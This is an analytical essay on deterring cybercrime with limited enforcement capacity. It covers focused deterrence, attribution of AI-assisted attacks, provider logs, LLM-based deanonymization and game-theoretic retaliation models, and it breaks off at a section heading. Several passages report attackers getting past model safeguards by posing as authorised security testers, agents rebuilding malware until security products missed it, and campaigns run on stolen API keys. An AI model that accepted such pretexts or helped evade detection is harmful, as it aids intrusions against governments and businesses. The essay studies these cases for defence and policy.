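Police who can pursue only a fixed number of cases can still bring crime down from a high level if they stop spreading those cases evenly. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer set out the theory in a 2009 paper, *The Dynamics of Deterrence*. Kleiman's summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round.

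If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of being punished and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than obeying would cost. So both break it, and the authorities punish one of them every round. Suppose the authorities then announce that if both offend, they will punish Al. Al would be certain to lose $15 by offending, so he obeys. That leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so he would also be certain to lose $15, and he obeys too. The authorities no longer have to punish anyone.

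The same approach works on the 50,000 potential fraudsters. Police announce that they will pursue offenders in a particular group of 5,000 before anyone else, using up to all 100 cases. Even if everyone in the group offends, each faces a 2% risk and an expected penalty of $10,000, twice the gain. They stop, which frees the 100 cases for the next 5,000 while the threat to the first group remains. Ten rounds cover everyone. People who ignore the threat limit the scheme. If 50 in each group kept offending and the police pursued all of them, two groups would use up the entire capacity.

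People also need to know that they are in the group. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of programmes against gun violence and other crime, stresses that these programmes deliver their threats directly to the people they target. Kleiman warns against bluffing, because if the police fail to carry out one threat, people are less likely to believe the next.

Kleiman cited a probation programme in Hawaii and a drug crackdown in High Point, North Carolina, as proof that such schemes are feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying they reduce crime. Tax collection provides a cleaner test. In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) worked with a district of Lima, Peru, where 13,432 people were late with their property tax. The district could order only about 400 garnishments (seizures of money from a taxpayer's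 bank account) a month.

The researchers randomly assigned some taxpayers to the usual method of threatening most people at once. They ranked the others by how much each was likely to pay. Every week, the top 400 who still owed most of their tax got a deadline, on average six weeks away, to pay or face garnishment. The next 400 got a promise of garnishment within 12 weeks. The rest learned only what they owed and that they might move up the list. As people paid, others took their places.

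Over five months the district made almost the same number of garnishments in each group, 533 under the ranking and 531 under the usual method. It collected 9.2% more from the ranked taxpayers, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few large payments. It also sent them a third as many notices and legal writs.

That is a useful gain for no extra enforcement, but far smaller than the collapse in offending that the theory predicts. Taxpayers often took weeks to respond to threats that a rational person would have acted on at once. A legal writ increased payment about as much as a place in the top group, even though the district often failed to follow up on writs, so people were responding to more than the likelihood of enforcement. Those at the bottom of the ranking became slightly less likely to pay, because the announcement also showed them that they were not a priority.

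### Offenders whom police cannot name or reach

The Lima district knew every taxpayer's name, address and debt. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* proposes the same approach for insurance fraud. It could also work there, because an insurer can write to each of its customers. But authorities can't send a warning letter to an invoice fraudster they know only by a rented server.

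Police can get around this by ranking offences instead of people. In another of Kleiman's examples, 1,000 commuters park illegally because one attendant can write only 100 tickets a day. The attendant then begins each day's ticketing at the front of the lot. Drivers in front learn that a ticket is certain and leave, so the attendant reaches further back, until the whole lot is clear. The attendant doesn't need to know who owns the cars, because the drivers know where they parked. Police could similarly announce that they will pursue attacks on hospitals first, and every attacker would know whether that applied to them.

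Some attackers would respond by choosing schools instead. This is displacement, an offender's move to another target, tool, supplier or place after enforcement. It does no harm in the parking lot, because the drivers only move to where the attendant is heading next. Online, attackers can always find another kind of victim, and the police may reach the limit of the cases they can bring before they have covered every category. Even so, moving attackers away from hospitals would have some value, and it would restore some of the marginal deterrence that Stigler wanted.

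Ransomware groups are a more promising target than lone fraudsters because they operate under names. The ten variants most often reported to the FBI in 2025 accounted for 56.8% of reported ransomware incidents, so a public list of ten priorities would cover more than half of them. But the FBI also identified 63 new variants that year. A group could leave the list by starting again under a new name, unless investigators can show that the same people are behind both names.

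Jurisdiction is the harder problem. Police have almost no capacity to arrest an offender in a country that refuses to cooperate, so putting that person first in the queue adds almost nothing to their risk of arrest. No single authority sets the order, either. If police in 20 countries each choose their own priorities, an offender may be 20th on every list. Concentrated enforcement could therefore work against fraudsters in cooperating countries, provided that their police forces agree on a common order and publish it. Elsewhere, police have to target what they can reach, such as servers or money. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* (2026) recommends disrupting criminals' structures and revenue models as well as prosecuting individuals.

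### Cheaper investigations

Police can use AI too. K is roughly the enforcement budget divided by the cost of a case, so if AI halves that cost, police in the example can handle 200 cases a year instead of 100. That brings the tipping point back up to 10,000 after cheaper attacks have doubled the gain. Halving the cost does much less once fraud has spread. If all 50,000 people are offending for a gain of $10,000, police would have to handle more than 1,000 cases a year to deter them, which would require cutting the cost of each case by over 90%.

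A cut that large is unlikely, because much of the cost comes from work that AI can't do. Officers still have to arrest the suspect, another country may have to agree to extradition, and a court has to hold a trial. If these steps make up half the cost of a case, even free analysis of the evidence would only double the number of cases.

AI could probably help police most by sorting complaints. The FBI receives almost 3,000 a day, and software that finds complaints sharing a bank account or a phrase could combine a thousand small ones into one large case. Police would then need to keep up only with the number of offenders, which may be growing much more slowly than the number of offences. AI may also help police identify those offenders.

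Little public evidence exists so far on how many more cases AI lets police complete. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual assessment of internet crime, refers to a widening "velocity gap" that police must overcome as AI tools become more accessible. Europol has an interest in larger police budgets, but police do have more need than fraudsters to check AI's work. A fraudster loses five cents when an AI agent writes to the wrong bookkeeper, while a detective whose AI picks the wrong suspect may search an innocent person's home. Someone therefore has to check the detective's result, which takes up part of the time the AI saved.

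## Tracing an AI-assisted attack to its author

Attribution, the work of identifying who is responsible for an attack, usually starts with a suspicious file or a strange internet address on a victim's computer, and rarely with a suspect's name. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes the rest of the work as reducing uncertainty on three levels. Technical analysts ask how the intruder got in, operational analysts ask what kind of campaign it was, and senior officials ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the first level to the last, because analysts can learn from a malicious program how an attack worked but rarely why anyone wanted it.

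The work can be divided further into five steps:

| Step | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | What happened on the victim's system? | Malicious files, log entries, internet addresses |
| Cluster | Which other attacks came from the same group? | Reused code, servers and methods |
| Machine | Which computers did the attackers use? | Hosting records, traffic logs |
| Person | Who was using them? | Payments, registrations, nicknames, photographs |
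| Sponsor | Who ordered or paid for the attack? | Employment records, intercepted messages, informants |

Rid and Buchanan give an example from 2014 that covers the later steps. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at CrowdStrike, noticed the nickname "cpyy" in several related breaches and used registration data to connect it to someone called Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's online photo album, which had a folder named "office". Details in the pictures matched the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

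A mistake at any step can make the attribution wrong. If investigators are 90% sure of each of the four links from traces to sponsor, assuming the earlier links are right, the whole chain has about a 66% chance of being right. Intelligence agencies can avoid relying on a single chain. When spies broke into the US Defense Department and NASA in the late 1990s, American investigators combined forensic data with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings. They attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* says that states have become better at attribution and, contrary to conventional wisdom, have attributed much of the significant activity.

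### How much proof each response needs

An AI company can ban an account without knowing who owns it. It needs only enough evidence to convince itself that the user broke its rules, and a customer banned by mistake loses access to a service.

To impose sanctions, a government must name a person or organisation. US officials must have reason to believe that the target meets the legal criteria, and they may rely on classified material and second-hand reports. In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned six hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry, and asserted that two members of the group had also stolen data from an Iranian telecoms company. Uren (2026) points out in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* that the Treasury offered nothing to corroborate this second claim.

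A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can challenge the evidence. Prosecutors can convict a hacker without proving who the sponsor was, but they must show that the defendant was the person at the keyboard. A government that wants to punish a foreign state must instead establish who the sponsor was. Rid and Buchanan observe that governments decide for themselves when attribution is good enough to act on.

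An 80% chance that investigators have found the invoice fraudster might justify a closer look at a bank account, but it would not be enough in court. Investigators never get that far with most attempts. Rid and Buchanan note that investigators match their effort to the damage, and an invoice that a bookkeeper deletes does no damage. Combining many small cases into a large one depends on clustering, which AI makes harder.

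### Clues from tools and skill

Clustering works because attackers reuse code and servers to save labour. Rare code is the best evidence of a shared origin. Researchers concluded that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared modules that hardly anyone else had. If an AI agent can write a new program cheaply, attackers save less labour by reusing code and have less reason to do it, so they may leave fewer such links.

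The skill an attack required also used to narrow the list of suspects. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on operations that misused its Claude models, says that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. Its cases include a lone French-speaking hacktivist, several criminals and a Russian espionage group. Each attacked many victims in a campaign that, a year earlier, would have required multiple skilled people. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

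Anthropic's conclusion is persuasive for ordinary network intrusions, the kind of attack it observed. It probably doesn't extend to an attack like Stuxnet, whose makers needed real centrifuges for testing. Very few suspects could get those, however good their software was.

The Russian group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established Russian espionage group. GTG-20006's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use on disposable servers.

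Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing signatures, the patterns by which security software recognises a malicious file. Each new signature made more work for the attackers. Attackers can now have an AI agent rewrite the file, and Anthropic argues that AI has shifted that work back onto defenders, "at least in theory". It gives no figures for how long a rebuild took. Even with the malware rebuilt, Anthropic learned one operator's nickname, and the targets, such as Ukrainian officials and drone makers, still fitted Russian espionage. Attackers can't easily change their targets, because those are the people they are paid to spy on.

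#### Seven tools and one shared folder

Bitdefender, a Romanian security company, investigated a group whose tools had much less in common from the start. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) describes how the group targeted governments in Central Asia with seven families of remote access tools, programs that let an intruder control someone else's computer. Five of the families were previously undocumented. The developers used four programming languages and changed encryption keys, server addresses and file names between versions.

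Bitdefender has medium confidence that these developers had help from AI. They left test functions in finished programs and placeholder text where an encryption key should have been. Two of the tools also have very similar designs but are written in different programming languages, which is easy to do by giving an AI model the same plan twice. None of this is conclusive, since human programmers also forget to remove test code.

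The operators used one tool, DriveSilkRAT, to deliver the other six. This linked tools that might have looked like the work of several unrelated groups to investigators who compared only the code. DriveSilkRAT also received commands through a shared Google Drive folder, so Google's servers recorded when the operators issued them. Those timestamps are harder to alter than dates in the attackers' own files, but Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours are easy to fake, and the operators could have chosen to work odd hours. Bitdefender had only 37 timestamps and plotted them in China's time zone, which Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share.

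Other evidence for a Chinese link includes the choice of victims, internet addresses belonging to a Chinese telecoms company, and an older tool that Cisco researchers had tied to a China-based group. Bitdefender has medium confidence in that link and declines to name a group, because Chinese hacking groups often share tools. That sharing already made it harder to sort attacks by group before AI, but Uren expects the sorting to become much harder if other groups work as SilkParasite does.

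### Exposing tools and exposing people

Publishing an attribution can hurt an attacker even if nobody is arrested. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying campaign, dismantled it within an hour of exposure in 2014. Exposure does not reliably have this effect, though. The group behind another campaign, NetTraveler, moved its control servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

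Uren argues that exposure like Bitdefender's would once have set a group back significantly, but that SilkParasite will return relatively quickly because AI speeds up its development. If investigators expose a group once a year and each exposure interrupts its work for 41 days, the group loses about 11% of its working time. If AI cut the interruption to three days, the group would lose less than 1%, and investigators would have to expose it about 14 times a year to have the same effect.

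That is a forecast, and nobody appears to have measured how long SilkParasite went quiet after August 2026. The Chinese unit's 41 days may also have included time spent waiting for new orders or for the publicity to fade, and AI would not shorten those waits.

However, new code does not help a hacker whose name and employer are public. Where investigators can identify the people behind an attack, exposing them should therefore keep more of its deterrent effect than exposing their malware. Anthropic came close to exposing individuals in a group it calls GTG-10007, which targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in the Chinese province of Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

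Identifying the students didn't reveal who they worked for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the material collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't name a sponsor. The students could have been working for a government agency or a contractor, or gaining experience for their careers.

### Signs of danger among 832 banned accounts

If sophistication no longer shows who an attacker is, it may not show which attackers are the most dangerous either. That matters to police who can pursue only a few cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

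Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of different attack techniques had a similar correlation, 0.27. The median user worked with 16 techniques, which the researchers say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier. Whether people used a chatbot, a programming agent or a direct connection to the model also made no significant difference.

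The best remaining sign of danger was lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others in the same network. Only 54 of the users got help from AI with this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Stealing stored passwords and planting hidden access points on web servers were also several times more common among the highest-risk users. Writing and disguising malware were too common to distinguish the highest-risk users from the rest.

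This result follows partly from Anthropic's risk score, which gives these hands-on activities the most weight. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before testing skill, to avoid circularity, but they describe no similar correction for lateral movement. The pattern is still plausible, since someone moving through a hospital's network is closer to doing harm than someone writing code at home.

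Hands-on techniques may not distinguish the most dangerous users for long. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. Guru and colleagues expect these techniques to become ordinary, after which the most dangerous users will stand out by the software they build to let AI run a whole attack. One espionage group already received the maximum risk score of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used.

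### What provider logs can show

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how the group GTG-1002 used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. The victims' systems could have recorded the break-ins, but Anthropic's logs also covered the attackers' side of the operation.

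The logs recorded intentions and targets as well as actions. The operators chose which organisations to attack and told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests. That lie could help a prosecutor show that they knew they were doing something wrong. Requests arrived at several per second, too fast for a person to type. The agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing findings and approving an attack, and the agent worked on it for one to four hours.

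Those approvals are probably the most valuable evidence for attribution. An agent can work all night, so the timing of its activity reveals little about where its user lives. But the user has to be awake to approve a break-in, so the approval times in a provider's logs can reveal the user's working hours.

Anthropic didn't publish any working hours for GTG-1002. It had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it didn't explain why, and its report contained no internet addresses or other technical indicators. Commenters on *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, complained that the report was marketing, and one reader mentioned another blogger's request for traces that defenders could look for on their own networks.

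The same reader pointed to a possible answer in Anthropic's report, which says the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Such tools give defenders few distinctive files to look for, which could explain why Anthropic published no malware signatures. But the attackers must still have used servers, and the addresses of those servers would have been useful. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the critics directly, though its September 2026 report lists internet addresses and other indicators for several cases.

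Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details makes an attribution more credible, lets other researchers improve it and helps potential victims defend themselves. Companies and governments may still have good reasons to protect their methods. Outsiders have to take the attribution of GTG-1002 to China largely on trust. A court would require evidence, and could order a company to hand over far more than the company chose to publish, if it had checked its users' identities and kept the records.

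#### Where the logs stop

Provider logs lead to an account, which may not belong to the person responsible. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to a single account and traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites' political slant varied by audience, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic could not confirm who the agency's customers were, because they had no need to use Claude themselves.

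Stolen credentials are a more serious problem. Businesses connect their software to an AI model with an API key, a secret code that charges the use to its owner. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic. An investigator who looked only at the account name would have suspected the owner of a stolen key. Reading the requests could still help the investigator tell the attacker from the owner, since a shop that normally uses Claude to answer customers has no reason to search a political party's website for weaknesses.

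A company also sees only what happens on its own service. An attacker who plans with one company's model and writes code with another's splits the evidence between them, and neither may have enough to recognise the attack.

### An intrusion with no known model

Over four days in July 2026, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, got into 85 user accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records, according to Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the intrusion. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI-assisted attacks had come from overseas, but said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026).

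Dream had no provider logs, but it found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the operation, as CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes. The files showed that the attackers had built their system from two open-source frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, and got past the model's safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised test.

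There is much less evidence about who carried out the attack. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, reports that the operators communicated in Simplified Chinese, while the stolen data was in the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. The attackers moved from a government portal to the nuclear safety agency and then to energy companies, an order that fits known Chinese intelligence priorities. Tenable cautions that the attribution relies solely on Dream, another security company. Liu's CNN article, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, reports that neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm where the attack came from.

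Simplified Chinese is standard in Singapore as well as mainland China. Rid and Buchanan already considered language clues relatively easy to fake in 2014, and an AI agent can now write fluent notes in whatever language its user requests. Overall, the published evidence makes a mainland Chinese operator likely, but it doesn't identify a person or show whether the Chinese government was involved.

Lee notes that Dream also couldn't determine which model the agents used. CyberScoop refers to open-source models, but open-source frameworks can run on closed models too. If the attackers used a closed model, a company may have records of every request, but no AI company has any if they ran an open-weight model on their own computers. Even an online service may be of little help to investigators if it is in China, since the developers of Chinese models do not report criminal misuse, according to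 Lee.

Investigators could at least try to find out which company to ask. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traps that attacking agents use as they work, and the agents' behaviour then helps to identify the model and the software running it. When told to conceal this information, the agents named their model less accurately, but their writing still provided clues. The method works only when an agent comes across a trap, and it can't identify the user, since many people may use the same model.

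#### Records that attackers leave behind

Dream's archive points to another source of evidence, which doesn't depend on an AI company's cooperation. Agents need written instructions and notes to resume a long task, and careless users leave them where others can find them. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from the university security centre UT Austin RSOC, quotes the reasoning that the Zhuhai hacker's agent recorded when it changed targets. Such records can distinguish what a person ordered from what an agent chose, which could be very important for proving intent.

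Leaked records can also help with clustering. Trend Micro, a security company, obtained conversations between an AI agent and a group that had broken into six Mexican government bodies around the end of 2025. The details matched a news report about an unnamed group, and technical indicators in a later report confirmed that the two groups were the same.

Investigators can't rely on such leaks. Attackers who keep their records private are much less likely to appear in published cases, so those cases probably make attackers who use AI look more careless than they are. Still, Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing evidence usually came from an operator's mistake, and AI agents working for an operator can now make such mistakes too.

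### Using AI to put a name to an account

Investigators can also use language models to read evidence. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) found that models substantially reduced the workload of cyber threat analysts but did poorly at complex reasoning, such as working out which attack techniques a report described. Models may be better at linking an anonymous account to a person, because much of that work is searching and comparing.

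*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked the agent to find the person by searching the web. It declined to answer in 86 cases and named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and could replace hours of work by a human investigator.

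The researchers also built a system that chooses from a fixed set of candidates, with an adjustable certainty threshold for naming a match. When the threshold was set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system matched 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. At the same level of accuracy, it found only 2.8% of the matches when linking Reddit users' accounts across different film forums.

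Criminals would probably be harder to identify than these people, who volunteered their own names. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly may not care much about anonymity. They also tried the agent on interviews with 33 scientists whose names Anthropic had removed before publication. It identified nine, in the researchers' judgement, and gave the wrong name for two others. The researchers regard these results as a threat to privacy. The method that could help police find a fraudster could also help a government find dissidents.

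The number of false matches also depends on whom investigators search for. Suppose police have 1,000 anonymous accounts, and only 100 belong to people whom a web search could identify. If the agent finds 67% of those people, it gives 67 correct names. In the Hacker News test it gave a wrong name in about 7.4% of cases, and Lermen and colleagues argue that this rate should carry over to real accounts. If it does, the 1,000 searches would also produce about 74 wrong names, so more than half of the people named would be innocent.

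Requiring more certainty before naming anyone would help considerably. If the stricter system performed as well on these accounts as it did in its own test, it would give about 45 correct names and five wrong ones. The list would cost a few thousand dollars at most and would be very useful for further investigation, but about one in ten people on it would have had nothing to do with the accounts.

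## Punishment when the culprit is uncertain

A government willing to punish an attacker may still hold back because it isn't sure who the attacker is. Suppose it acts only when it is at least 75% sure, and its investigators identify the right attacker with that much confidence in four cases out of ten. A penalty as bad for the attacker as losing $500,000 then becomes an expected penalty of $200,000, even though nobody doubts the government's resolve.

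How sure investigators can be depends on the number of suspects as well as on the evidence. Suppose they find evidence that is nine times as likely if suspect X is guilty as if any one of the others is. If all n suspects were equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the probability that X is guilty is 9/(9 + n − 1).

| Suspects | Probability that X is guilty | How many times likelier the evidence must be to reach 90% |
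|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 69% | 36 |
| 10 | 50% | 81 |
| 20 | 32% | 171 |

AI adds suspects by letting people with little skill carry out attacks that only a few groups could manage before. But each new suspect adds doubt only in proportion to how likely they are to attack. If X is behind half of all such attacks and 19 others share the rest, the same evidence still makes X 90% likely to be guilty. AI should therefore weaken attribution more in fraud, where almost anyone might have a motive, than in spying on a nuclear agency.

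### Hiding behind the usual suspect

Since past behaviour affects who looks guilty, one attacker's conduct can protect another. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a mathematical model of this. It has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all the available evidence, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The signal can mislead in three ways:

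- In a false alarm, the defender sees an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a Russian attempt on its voter database that turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.
- In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. Iran at first put the damage from Stuxnet down to faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage.
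- In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker. American authorities concluded that Russian security agencies tried to cause one in 2016, by posing as a lone Romanian hacker to hide their theft of the Democrats' emails.

The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party but loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates only if its belief that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure. An attacker attacks if its gain outweighs the extra risk of retaliation that attacking brings.

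Suppose X and Y are the only suspects in an attack, and the evidence is four times as likely if Y is guilty as if X is. If both attack equally often, Y is 80% likely to be guilty and the defender retaliates. If X starts attacking four times as often as Y, the probability that Y is guilty falls to 50% and the defender doesn't retaliate against Y. Y can then attack more with less risk of punishment, although neither Y nor the evidence has changed. Wolitzky told MIT News that automatically retaliating against Russia and China "gives North Korea and Iran impunity".

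This resembles Kleiman's enforcement swamping but has no tipping point, because suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If every attacker doubles its attacks, each is at least as suspect as before. In this model, AI therefore weakens deterrence if some groups adopt it much faster than others, but not if all groups become equally more active. The model leaves out investigators' limited time, which would still run short if all groups became more active.

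### When better detection leads to more attacks

Baliga and colleagues also show that getting better at detecting attacks can cause a defender to suffer more of them. In their example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Iran at first misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then improves its monitoring and detects them all, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks.

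| Attack | Iran misses it | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli, old monitoring | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli, new monitoring | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi, old or new monitoring | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old monitoring, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

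With the new monitoring, an attack that looks Saudi is more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Because a third of its attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack really is Israeli drops to 62%. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also starts attacking whenever it can.

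Iran starts barely above its threshold in the example, which therefore shows only that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence. In the model, detection is also useful only for retaliation, but a real defender can shut out an intruder it detects. And detecting more attacks always strengthens deterrence in the model if it doesn't make the defender worse at telling attackers apart. A company or ministry that uses AI to find more intrusions therefore has little reason to stop, though finding them may not deter attackers.

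Seeking more certain evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. If an apparent attack comes from a North Korean server but lacks the code, it now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States is less willing to retaliate. In the model's numerical example, the chance of an attack rises from 25% to 33%.

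### False flags and mistaken retaliation

In a false-flag attack, the attacker directs suspicion at someone else. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. In the model, an attacker who can imitate others prefers to imitate those who attack often and whose attacks are easy to detect and recognise. A distinctive style therefore helps investigators identify a group but also makes it a better group to imitate. AI should make such imitation easier, because an agent can copy a group's published methods as well as its language.

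Investigators can ask who benefits from an attack, but *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that this leads to false positives because motives are so common in cyberspace. The guilty can also claim that someone framed them with a false flag. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes Titan Rain, a series of intrusions that experts suspected the Chinese government of ordering, though rogue Chinese civilians or another country could have been responsible.

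Blaming the wrong party can be dangerous if the response is military. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, intruders took sensitive data from American military networks by way of Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. With capable AI agents, many more people could carry out attacks that are mistaken for those of a hostile state.

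#### When to blame anyone at all

Governments may also face pressure to name someone before they are sure. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty just after an attack encourages people to blame familiar enemies, who are also the most likely to be imitated in a false flag.

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model whether a victim should accuse an attacker. They call an attacker vulnerable if blame would hurt it, for instance through a counterattack or diplomatic damage. Accusing a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain g. Accusing an invulnerable one costs C, because the victim looks powerless or invites reprisals. Saying nothing costs n, for example in public criticism. A victim who doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces should accuse if the probability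 that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n)/(g + C)

If C is 10, g is 6 and n is 2, the victim government should be more than 50% confident before accusing anyone. If a public outcry raises n to 6, the threshold falls to 25%, even though the outcry has produced no new evidence.

Even a victim who knows who attacked may do better to keep quiet. Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Edwards and colleagues explain that Syria had no good way to punish Israel, so an accusation would only have made Syria look weak.

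Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. Attackers who are invulnerable to blame attack regardless, and vulnerable ones stop only if being blamed would hurt them more than the attack would help them. This describes a ransomware gang in a country that protects it quite well. It is less convincing as a general argument against attribution, because the basic game has only one possible attacker and so leaves out the benefit of sparing innocent suspects. They do recognise the danger of false blame in an extension of the game, where peace between two rivals can collapse if one blames the other for a third party's attack and the other strikes back.

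### How sure a government should be

A low threshold for retaliation punishes more innocent parties, and a high one excuses more guilty ones. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, treats this choice like choosing the cut-off for a medical test. Four allied countries vote on whether to retaliate. Each votes yes with one probability after a real attack by the suspect, and with a lower probability after a false alarm, which can be an accident or someone else's attack. In one of the paper's less favourable settings, those probabilities are 60% and 20%. The formula then gives these results:

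| Yes votes required | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 59% |
| 2 | 82% | 18% |
| 3 | 48% | 3% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.2% |

Requiring two votes produces the widest gap between the two columns, 64 percentage points. Requiring two votes out of four was also the best rule overall in Aambø's simulations. Across 13 settings, it led to retaliation after an average of 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms.

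Deterrence depends only on how much attacking raises a country's risk of retaliation, as in the model by Baliga and colleagues. A country that faces an 18% risk when it does nothing and an 82% risk when it attacks has less reason to hold back than it would if doing nothing carried no risk.

However, the widest gap isn't necessarily the best choice, because it gives the two errors equal weight and ignores how common false alarms are. If only one alarm in ten came from a real attack by the suspect, two-thirds of the retaliation under the two-vote rule would hit an innocent party. Requiring three votes would cut that to about a third, but more than half of the guilty would go unpunished.

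Aambø considers nuclear alliances and assumes that the four countries judge independently. Allies who share intelligence about a cyberattack might all fall for the same false flag, and their four votes would then be little more reliable than one.

A milder response does less harm if a government blames the wrong culprit, but Baliga and colleagues find that having one available can weaken deterrence, because the government may use it in place of a severe one. For example, a government that would have frozen a ministry's assets when 80% sure of its guilt might issue a public rebuke instead. Adding a more destructive option always strengthens deterrence in the model, but the model leaves out some objections to such options, such as the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

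Governments could also set their rules for retaliation in advance. In the model, a defender that can commit to a policy suffers fewer attacks, though it may do best by retaliating less than it otherwise would when the evidence is especially ambiguous. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) therefore advise the United States to retaliate aggressively when an attack's origin is clear and to show restraint when it isn't.

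### An exercise in Singapore

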